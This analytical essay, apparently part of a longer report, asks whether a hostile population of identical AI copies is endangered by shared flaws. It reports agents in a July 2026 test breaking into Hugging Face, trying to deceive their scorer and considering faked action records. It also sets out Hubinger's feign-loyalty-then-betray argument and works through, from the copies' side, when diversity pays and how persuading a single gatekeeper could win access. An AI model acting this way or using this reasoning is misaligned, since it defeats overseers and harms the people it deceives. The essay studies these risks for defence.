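Fine-tuned variants have different weights, but they inherit much from the model they started as. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how this limits their independence. Let q be the chance that a variant gets a particular input wrong, which depends on the base model it came from. For k variants that developers fine-tune independently:

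chance that all k fail, shared base = average of qᵏ over the possible bases

chance that all k fail, separate bases = (average of q)ᵏ

Sharing a base never makes joint failure less likely and can make it much more likely. Suppose one base in five has a weakness that gives each of its variants a 50 percent chance of failing, and the other four bases are sound. The average chance of failure is then 10 percent. Five exact copies of one variant would all fail one time in ten. Five variants of a shared base would all fail one time in 160, and five variants of separate bases would all fail one time in 100,000.

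Fine-tuning clearly helps in this example. But if the weak base made failure certain, all the variants of a shared base would fail together one time in five, however many there were. The error correlations reported earlier are consistent with this, since those for such variants fall between those for exact copies and those for unrelated models. Hidden triggers are a particular worry because some survive further training.

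### Separately written programs

Training a separate model for each part of the population avoids the shared base, but separately developed models may still fail together. Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

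Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a well-tested reference program.

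Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on 127 cases, about a tenth as many, if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

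Using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, which turned up at both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches individual slips but misses shared misunderstandings. Either explanation could apply to AI models too.

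The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

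### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models working through five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, when 115 were expected.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification in effect asked for the smallest circle that could contain three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different coding tools reduced the overlap in failures only modestly. When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65 percent of the time if they came from the same tool and 55 percent of the time if they came from different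 tools.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three that followed the majority failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for much of the difference. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases each, because once two members shared the common mistake, the group had nearly the whole set of failures. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the entry tests failed on any case. Including one would have given a group at least one member that didn't fail, but the other two could still have outvoted it.

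Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and kept one program for each combination of tool, model and language. They traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of them.

### Models from different developers

A developer's name is also a weak guide to how a model will fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the models' writing. They compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using a compression program, which saves more space when it compresses two texts together if the texts share patterns. They then removed the part of the difference that came only from how often each character appeared.

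They then looked at how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common scored 0.167, and those with the fewest scored 48 percent lower, at 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared mistakes, as the most similar pairs scored 0.141 and the least similar scored 0.139.

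A population could use a test like this to pick models that fail together less often, even without access to their weights. But the most different pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance, and the overall relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and did not test whether groups chosen this way work better.

### What more training runs cannot fix

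Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures that come from the training data from those that come from chance events during training. Suppose a certain kind of case makes up a share p of all possible examples, and a developer collects m examples at random. Then:

chance that the data contain no such case = (1 − p)ᵐ

If a case appears on average once in a million examples, a training set of a million examples has a 37 percent chance of missing it. All models trained on that set would then lack the same information, and they might all fail when the case arose. Training more models on the same data would not help, but adding data would. With five million examples, the chance of missing the case falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires the amount of data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ).

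Other failures depend on random choices during training, such as the starting values of the weights. Training several models on the same data can then help, because most of them will get the input right. For example, a method might get an input wrong in 5 percent of runs, and give the same answer 99 percent of the time when it repeats its random choices on fresh data. For at least nine datasets in ten, the chance that five models trained on the same data with different random choices all fail is then at most 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

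Methods that meet this condition can need a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train each model on separate data. Each model may then be less skilled, because it learns from only part of the available data. Truly separate data may also be hard to find, since developers take much of their training text from the same public web. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classification, so they are only a guide to how large language models would behave.

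### When five types are better than one

Call the copies that share one set of weights a type. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that people find and use a flaw that disables a given type. If the whole population is one type, it falls with a probability of 0.30. If it consists of five equal types whose flaws are independent, the number that fall follows the same arithmetic as tossing five weighted coins:

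chance that three or more fall = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

chance that all five fall = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

The table repeats the calculation for easier and harder targets.

| Chance that any given type falls | One type: everything falls | Five types: at least one falls | Five types: three or more fall | Five types: all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
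| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Splitting the copies into five types doesn't change the average share lost, but it makes losing all of them much less likely. Diversity helps most if a single surviving type can rebuild the population. In a population of 300 million split into five equal types, the surviving type would have 60 million copies, which could load their own weights onto the machines that had stopped. But the rebuilt population would be a monoculture again, so people would need only one more flaw to stop it.

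Diversity can hurt the copies if they need a majority, for instance because they decide by vote or need most of their computers to hold people off. If each type has a 70 percent chance of falling, a population of five types loses its majority 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a population of one type.

These figures depend heavily on the types failing independently. If a tenth of each type's 30 percent risk came from a cause that would disable all five, such as a mistake in their common training data, the chance of losing everything would be about 0.03 instead of 0.002. Five types would still be much safer from total loss than one, but adding more would not remove the shared risk, just as in the earlier common-cause model.

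The table also assumes that people do as well against each of five types as they would against one. If they divided a fixed amount of effort equally among the five, and their chance of success built up steadily with effort, their chance against each type would drop from 30 to about 7 percent. They would then defeat three or more types only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the copies would also have to divide their defensive work among five sets of weights, which could leave each type easier to attack.

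### What variety would cost

Training would take the most resources. Shape of Code notes that writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. In Karnofsky's example, creating four more types from scratch would take as much computing as the whole population uses in four years. Some of the new types might also be unusable. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 69 programs failed the entry tests, including 12 cases where the AI did not produce the required program at all. Copies could save computing by training smaller models, but these would be less capable.

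Different types would also find it harder to share improvements. If one identical copy learns a skill through extra training, all the others can gain it by loading the new weights. A different type would have to learn the skill separately, and a repair to one set of weights would not fit another. The types might also come to specialise in different work, which is efficient but could make the population dependent on all of them. If each of five types did an essential job that no other could do, losing any one would stop the whole effort. If each type had an independent 30 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one would be 83 percent.

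Differing goals could be a bigger problem for a hostile population than any of this. Training shapes a model's goals as well as its abilities, so a separately trained model might not share the copies' goals. It could then refuse to take part, bargain with people or reveal the plan. The copies would have to check each new model's goals before trusting it, just as people have to with the AIs they train. Fine-tuning would probably change goals less than a new training run would, but it would also leave more of the shared flaws in place.

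A population might therefore settle for one main type and keep a single unrelated model in reserve, switched off and out of people's reach. This would take one extra training run. If the two models had independent flaws and each had a 30 percent chance of being defeated, both would be defeated 9 percent of the time. The true risk could be lower, because people could not practise attacking a model they had never seen. But the reserve would be useful only if something survived to switch it on and the reserve model then continued what the others had begun.

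## Do the gains from being alike outweigh the shared weakness?

Identical copies would have four advantages that a mixed population would have to work for. They would start with the same goals, to the extent that those goals come from the weights, so they would seldom need to bargain before helping one another. They could trust one another with little checking, since a copy can judge how another would treat a secret by considering what it would do itself. They could predict one another without communicating, as did the copies that matched each other's answers in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. And they could replace a lost member by loading the same file again, whereas an army may wait decades to replace an experienced general.

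People could turn some of the advantages of being alike against the copies. A captured copy might reveal where the others would hide, and a person who can imitate a copy might receive the trust that copies give one another.

### Losing nine members in ten

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers what emulations could gain from copying if they did not mind being deleted. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save one emulation's state while it is rested and alert, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best pupil as the template for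 the next generation, and delete the others.

The group could check loyalty in much the same way. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so it could test some of them in staged situations, inspect their software, and then rely on the rest for the short time before replacing them. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police from such saved states, with up to one copy to watch each of the other residents.

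Shulman also imagines a war between a superorganism and a society of individuals who care about their own survival. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. If the individuals attacked, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. If the superorganism attacked, it would lose copies of a kind it already deletes and replaces every day, and it could rebuild them on new hardware paid for by the spoils of war. If it began with 300 million members, the 30 million survivors would have to double fewer than four times to restore its population.

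Shulman does not discuss a weakness that every copy shares. The weapons in his example leave the surviving copies as sound as they were before, but a flaw in the weights is also in every replacement. Suppose a fresh copy runs for an average time T before it meets an input that stops it, and the group takes a time r to notice and start another. Then:

share of copies working = T ÷ (T + r)

If a copy meets the input after eight hours on average and a replacement takes five minutes, 99 percent of the copies are working at any moment, and the attack is only a nuisance. If every copy reads the input within a minute of starting, only 17 percent are working. The resilience Shulman describes holds if copies rarely encounter the flaw, but not if people can trigger it almost as soon as a copy starts.

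Replacement works better when the damage is in a copy's context. If a copy has come to believe something false, restoring the saved state removes the belief, much as a sandbox stopped AgentWorm by discarding the files the worm had changed. But restoring also removes anything the copy learned about the attack, so the same message can fool the replacement unless a surviving copy leaves a warning where new copies will read it.

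Shulman does propose mixing lineages to police treaties between rival superorganisms. Inspection teams would include copies from each, all able to raise the alarm independently. His reason is that the rivals distrust each other, but the mix would also keep a flaw in one lineage from disabling the whole team.

A group that accepts losses so easily would be hard to threaten. A human government might give in to an enemy that could disable 90 percent of its people, but a superorganism might not. People would need an attack that could also disable the remaining 10 percent.

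### All at once or not at all

Similarity between AIs could also affect how much warning people get. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the first highly capable AIs would probably be very similar. Training one would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of the leading system, and competitors would imitate the method that had already worked. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which would tend to pass on its goals. As a result, he argued, either nearly all these AIs would have the goals their makers intended or nearly none would.

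Suppose the AIs are hostile but pretend to be loyal, because people would switch off any they caught. If the AIs had different goals, one might act too early because its developers could replace it or another AI could act first. Copies with the same goals have less reason to hurry, since a successor or a rival would probably have those goals too. They could wait until they were strong enough and then all turn on people at once, so people would have no small, failed betrayal to learn from.

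For example, suppose the world depends on five AIs, each with a 20 percent chance of being hostile. If they are copies of one model, there is a 20 percent chance that all five are hostile and an 80 percent chance that none is. If their goals are independent, the chance that at least one is hostile rises to 67 percent, but the chance that all five are falls to about one in 3,000. Variety therefore makes it more likely that some AI is hostile, but almost always leaves loyal AIs that could report the hostile ones or help stop them.

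Critics objected that AIs built the same way need not have the same goals. Developers train one base model for many jobs using different data, and its goals may depend on that later training. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, further training mostly shows it which task to do rather than changing its goals. The planted triggers that survived later training give his reply a little support, though a trigger is much simpler than a goal. Neither side had measurements of models' goals.

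Another objection was that even identical systems can have conflicting interests. If every copy wants to keep itself running, they come into conflict when there is not enough hardware for all of them. Humans are also built alike and often fail to cooperate. Hubinger expected copies to settle such conflicts fairly easily. The conflict over hardware hardly arises in Shulman's superorganism, but only because its members have already accepted deletion.

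The longest dispute was about whether there would be warnings. Even if all AIs had the same goals, a hostile one might be too clumsy to hide its deception, or researchers might expose it in a laboratory. Hubinger thought a joint betrayal would be harder to bungle, and by warnings he meant events that caused real harm, so he did not count laboratory findings. Another participant compared the AIs to a ship's crew, whose discontent can grow gradually without the captain noticing, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they can win. One critic eventually accepted that people may never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but still expected them to discover smaller deceptions first. That seems the most defensible position, although small deceptions might not alarm people enough.

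If the copies acted without warning, people would also lose time to prepare. Finding a serious flaw might take months, so people would have to start looking while the AI still seemed loyal. They would at least have the weights then and could test copies openly.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents sent one another.

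The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of these tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started leaving messages in a software store that all the agents shared. This grew into a message board that about 1,200 agents used.

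About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as a research system comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and as the main driver of the incident. Both models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

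GPT-5.6 Sol agents may have been less likely to join the attack. The main set of transcripts from agents that used the board includes 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 95 percent of the 700 attackers ran the internal model, about 62 percent of its agents took part, compared with about 29 percent of Sol's. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have had different tasks or running times.

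### Why some agents did not join

About 500 agents used the board but didn't join the attack, and Wijk and colleagues don't directly account for most of them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined, so at most about 53 stayed out. The other 450 or so had probably stopped running before the attack started in earnest on 11 July, since agents that arrived during the attack usually joined very quickly.

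A few agents held back on ethical grounds. One decided that the activity was malicious and should be avoided. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task, or asked themselves whether it was ethical, but carried on. One of these reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

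The agents were talking to one another, so a rate above 90 percent doesn't show that their shared weights made them defect together, as Hubinger predicts similar AIs will. They also had similar tasks and the same reason to attack. An automated reading of transcripts from 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found that 97 hoped to learn something about the program that would score their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. Most agents with the same weights didn't attack, probably because many had tasks they could solve or never found the board.

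The agents did not wait for a safe moment, either. OpenAI says the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them. These agents were trying to pass a test and did little to hide from people. Hubinger's argument concerns AIs that deliberately wait for a chance to take over, so this incident does not refute it, but it does show that people can get a warning and still not act in time.

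An automated search of the transcripts also found no agent that tried to warn a human, though in three to six cases an agent considered it. If the 1,300 agents had decided independently, the lack of reports would suggest that fewer than about 0.23 percent of such agents would make one. In a population of 300 million, that would still allow up to about 690,000 informers. The incident therefore cannot show that a much larger conspiracy would stay secret, particularly if some of its members had other work and loyalties.

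### How well the agents worked together

Being alike seems to have helped the agents in several ways. They often understood very short messages with almost no context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing similar tasks. When the agent that founded the board was running low on its budget, a newer agent with the same task introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of other agents.

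OpenAI had also, in effect, tested what happens when a population of agents has to start again. On 6 July it had replaced the software store after a security problem, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. New agents began the test late the next day, and within about 20 hours some of them were using the new store to communicate. They had no memory of the earlier board but recreated this way of communicating, much as a fresh copy of a saved state would bring back an old flaw.

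Some agents behaved a little like the members of Shulman's superorganism. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it cannot report how the scorer checked it. Some agents set up programs to send that information to the board after they stopped, which helped the others but risked spoiling their own results. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents tried to crash their own target programs to see what would replace them. Many of the agents that took these risks had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, so they often sacrificed less than it might seem.

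But copies of one model did not always have the same interests. One agent that had promised to run a risky experiment tried to delay it by two hours, and gave way only after another agent pressed it. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer removed its own program just before submitting, because it thought the risk to its result was too high. The critics had in mind these conflicts, in which each agent wants success for itself.

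The agents did not automatically trust each other either. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. One recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature. When an agent proposed to email a researcher through a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. The two copies were in different positions and judged the plan differently, which in this case prevented some harm.

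### A false belief that hundreds shared

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They had taken this idea from the research paper about the test, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

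Because of this one mistake, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn how the scorer worked. Some thought of faking records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests of a method for doing so. The agents did correct one another on other questions. When one agent wrongly predicted that their machines would soon restart, others quickly dismissed the prediction after it failed. But they could not check the belief about the scorer in the same way, because no agent was still running after its own scoring.

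The belief was reasonable, and a group of people who had read the same paper might have shared it. It is still the best real example here of a large population of copies holding a false belief for days. It also shows why people should be careful about planting false beliefs, since the agents acted on a false belief about their test by breaking into another company.

Losing many agents at once did more to stop them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but Wijk and colleagues do not know what. Activity fell sharply and had not returned to its former pace when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The survivors could have taken over the coordinators' roles, and one did become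 an important coordinator on 13 July. Having suitable replacements is evidently not enough if nobody starts them or passes on the work.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not notice them lying but could not rule it out. The totals and quoted messages are more reliable than the summaries of why agents acted as they did.

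### When uniformity pays

Whether the copies should stay alike depends on how much sameness helps them when they survive. Let u be the chance that people break a uniform population, and d the chance that they break a diverse one. Let Sᵤ and S_d be the chances that each achieves its aim if it survives. Uniformity is the better choice if:

(1 − u) × Sᵤ > (1 − d) × S_d

or, rearranged:

Sᵤ ÷ S_d > (1 − d) ÷ (1 − u)

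With u = 0.30 for one type and d = 0.16 for five types that need a majority, the right-hand side is 0.84 ÷ 0.70 = 1.20. To make up for the shared weakness, being alike has to raise the chance of success, given survival, by at least a fifth, for example from 50 to 60 percent. If the diverse population's chance is already above 83 percent, a rise that large is impossible because it would take the chance above 100 percent.

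The answer depends heavily on the risk and on how much of the population has to survive. The table shows the smallest improvement that would make one type as good as five types with independent flaws.

| Chance that any given type falls | Improvement needed if a majority must survive | Improvement needed if one type is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 20% | 43% |
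| 50% | None | 94% |
| 70% | None; uniformity wins unless it lowers success by more than 46% | 177% |

When usable flaws are rare, being identical does the copies little harm, and a small gain in coordination outweighs it. When people can defeat most types, the better choice depends on whether a single survivor could rebuild the population. If it could, then at 70 percent risk, coordination would have to be almost three times as valuable to make up for the danger of losing every copy.

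Several attacks would strengthen the case for diversity. Suppose people attack three times, using a new flaw each time, with the same chances of 0.30 and 0.16, and the population recovers fully between attacks. Uniformity would then have to raise the chance of success by about 73 percent, because 1.20³ ≈ 1.73. A cause that could disable every type would weaken the case for diversity, because diversity would offer less protection.

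Nobody has good values for these inputs. Published attack rates mostly concern single actions in tests, so they do not measure the chance that people could find and use a flaw that breaks a whole population (u). The chance for a diverse population (d) also depends on how far its types' flaws overlap, which researchers have measured for ordinary mistakes but much less for attacks. The advantage in coordination (Sᵤ ÷ S_d) is the least certain input. The attack on Hugging Face had no mixed group for comparison, and some agents with different weights joined the attackers after reading the same messages, so good communication may provide much of the coordination that sameness does. A fairer test would give identical and mixed groups of agents the same long project and compare how often each kind of group finished it.

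The copies would also have to consider whether a new type might betray them. Suppose four of the five types come from new training runs, each of those four has an independent chance of exposing the plan, and exposure would ruin it. With the original figures of 0.30 and 0.16, a 4.4 percent chance per new type would cancel the benefit of diversity. If one surviving type were enough to rebuild the population, the break-even chance would be about 8.5 percent. A hostile population that could not check new models' goals well enough to keep the risk below the break-even chance would do better to stay uniform, despite the shared flaw.

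## Are people exposed to the same danger?

People also share weaknesses, even though they are not copies of one another. They catch the same diseases and make many of the same errors of judgement. A hostile population of AIs could look for shared flaws in people, just as people might look for them in the copies. People may also rely on the model they need to disable, and if they leave a flaw in it unfixed so they can use it later, someone else could find it too.

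### Weaknesses that people share

The influenza pandemic of 1918 infected about a third of the world's population and killed about 3 percent, or roughly 50 million people. It reached almost every country, yet most of those infected recovered. People inherit different versions of the genes that help the immune system recognise an infection, and past illnesses leave them with different defences.

People also live under different institutions. The influenza killed about a fifth of the population in Western Samoa, where officials let an infected ship dock, but nobody in neighbouring American Samoa, where the governor imposed a quarantine. The two populations were biologically very similar, so the difference came from what their governments did.

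A hostile AI might try to design something worse than a natural disease, so past epidemics do not set an upper limit on the harm.

Persuasion could be a more direct way to exploit what people have in common. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

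| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After another eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

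The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The listeners were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. This looks like a weakness that many people share, and it resembles that of the trading copies that believed false commentary.

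### How far one message could reach

Differences between people gave them only limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 49 groups, defined by age, politics, personality and similar traits, and found that the AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. However, 52 percent of people who initially opposed a proposal did not support it after talking to the AI.

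The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

If 300 million copies each held one 14-minute conversation after another, they could talk to 8 billion people in a little over six hours. Access and attention would limit them, not labour. The people in the experiments had volunteered and were paid, but many others would lack a suitable device, never see a stranger's messages or ignore them. People also have different languages, news sources and loyalties, so one argument is unlikely to convince everyone.

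But a few people control the servers and the update channel, and the copies might need to persuade only some of them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with harmful aims could influence the people who audit it. Suppose 20 people can each give an AI access it should not have, and it has an independent 10 percent chance of persuading each of them. It has an 88 percent chance of persuading at least one. Because the 20 people differ, the AI is very unlikely to fool them all, but that offers no protection if any one of them can grant the access alone. If any three of them had to agree, the AI's chance of persuading enough people would be about 32 percent. If three named officials had to agree, its chance would be one in a thousand.

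An attacker also can't practise on an official by restarting them after each failure, as people could with an AI copy. It could still test a message on thousands of strangers.

### When people rely on the same model

An attack that works on every copy of a model works on useful copies as well as hostile ones. In the earlier example of a fast attack, the copies needed 27 hours to repair themselves. A hospital using the same weights could lose its AI for just as long if the attack reached it. An attack designed to spread would be hard to keep out.

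*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of many triage assistants, which help decide which patients need care first, all running on one clinical model. Each assistant might be safe enough alone, but together they could expose the hospital to more risk than it can accept. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their assistant on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one hospital loses its assistant on a typical day, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If all 100 assistants fail on the same day, no neighbour has capacity to spare.

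Insurers face the same problem, since they normally use the premiums of many customers to pay for the losses of a few. In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report based on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes two risks identified in the report. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one supplier, so a single breakdown affects them all. Correlation means that systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or ways of making decisions.

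Correlated errors are harder to detect because they may appear as scattered complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits against seemingly unconnected companies rather than as a single breakdown. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that a study by the insurer Zurich concludes that using several AI suppliers can give companies a false sense of security. *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports the study's warning that losses from AI errors could exceed what the insurance market can pay.

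These are informed opinions, mostly from one company's executives, and they don't measure how often such failures happen. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) covers a report by another insurer, Allianz Commercial, which finds that current claims would not put AI among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz thinks the true exposure is larger, partly because insurers record some AI losses under other headings. One of its categories, "AI-dependency loss", fits a deliberate shutdown well. It covers events that AI does not cause, but where the damage lasts longer or costs more because the business has no adequate way to work without AI.

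### What a shared failure could cost a market

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage investments for many clients. The simulation uses 33 years of returns from 20 large American companies, and in its standard version the agents manage 5 percent of the market. One test gives some agents falsely pessimistic information for five days and compares the result with the same market without that information.

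| Who receives the false information | Share of agents misled | Largest extra fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Every provider's agents | 100% | 1.2 to 1.3% |
| The dominant provider, based on consumer use of chatbots | 80% | 1.05% |
| The largest provider, based on business spending | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |

A fall of 1.05 percent is a loss of $105 billion for every $10 trillion of stock. That is serious but well short of a collapse, and most of the loss comes from the provider's large share of the agents. Dividing the agents among ten providers would cut the damage from one compromised provider by more than four-fifths, but it would not help if the same false information reached all ten.

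Using more providers did not reduce ordinary market-wide selling either. The agents' opinions mostly led them to sell one share and buy another. The whole market fell when many agents followed similar automatic rules, such as selling when prices became volatile or losses passed 15 percent. Varying the settings of those rules, spreading sales over five days and limiting trading during surges together reduced the simulation's measure of extreme selling by 63 percent. To avoid a simultaneous failure, people therefore have to vary what their AIs do as well as which models they use.

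In another test, Kohli, an independent researcher, replayed real crises with AI agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7 percent, by 8.6 percentage points, but not the slower decline of 2008. Kohli gave the agents fixed rules instead of running real language models, and left out traders who might profit by buying when the agents sold. Real losses could be very different, so the figures are best used to compare arrangements.

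The simulation also covers only agents that are misled, not agents that stop. An investment agent that stopped would no longer sell, so the market might suffer less than if the agent acted on a false belief. For a hospital, an assistant that stops may be safer than one that keeps giving wrong advice, provided the staff can manage without it. A false belief was potentially one of the most useful effects to cause in hostile copies, but it could also be one of the most harmful to everyone else who uses the model.

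### Helpers with the same flaw

People would probably need AIs to help them monitor a hostile population of AI copies, find its flaws and repair the damage. If those helpers ran the same weights as the copies, an attack used against the copies could disable the helpers too. The helpers might also fail to recognise the copies' mistakes. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes research by Goel and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance.

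Using an AI helper from another company may not remove this danger. Ross and colleagues compared the trading behaviour of seven models, in 21 pairs, and found that the more capable pairs acted more alike, while sharing a maker made no significant difference. In a later test, three models always traded in the right direction when the commentary was harmless. When the commentary was false and all the traders were copies of one model, they traded in the right direction 42, 54 and 68 percent of the time. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a false report that fools a hostile AI could also fool the AI that people rely on for warnings.

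Governments could face this problem in a crisis. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) imagines several governments whose similar AI advisers all mistake minor military exercises for preparations for war. Each government receives the same urgent advice and escalates. Although prue calls the scenario "somewhat absurd", it shows how agreement between supposedly independent advisers could make a mistake more convincing.

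The essay also describes how, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic part. A similar rule for AI could require essential services to keep a second model ready, preferably one shown in tests to fail on different inputs. The second model would also need different hardware to be fully independent, because most leading models run on Nvidia chips and a flaw in those chips could affect them all.

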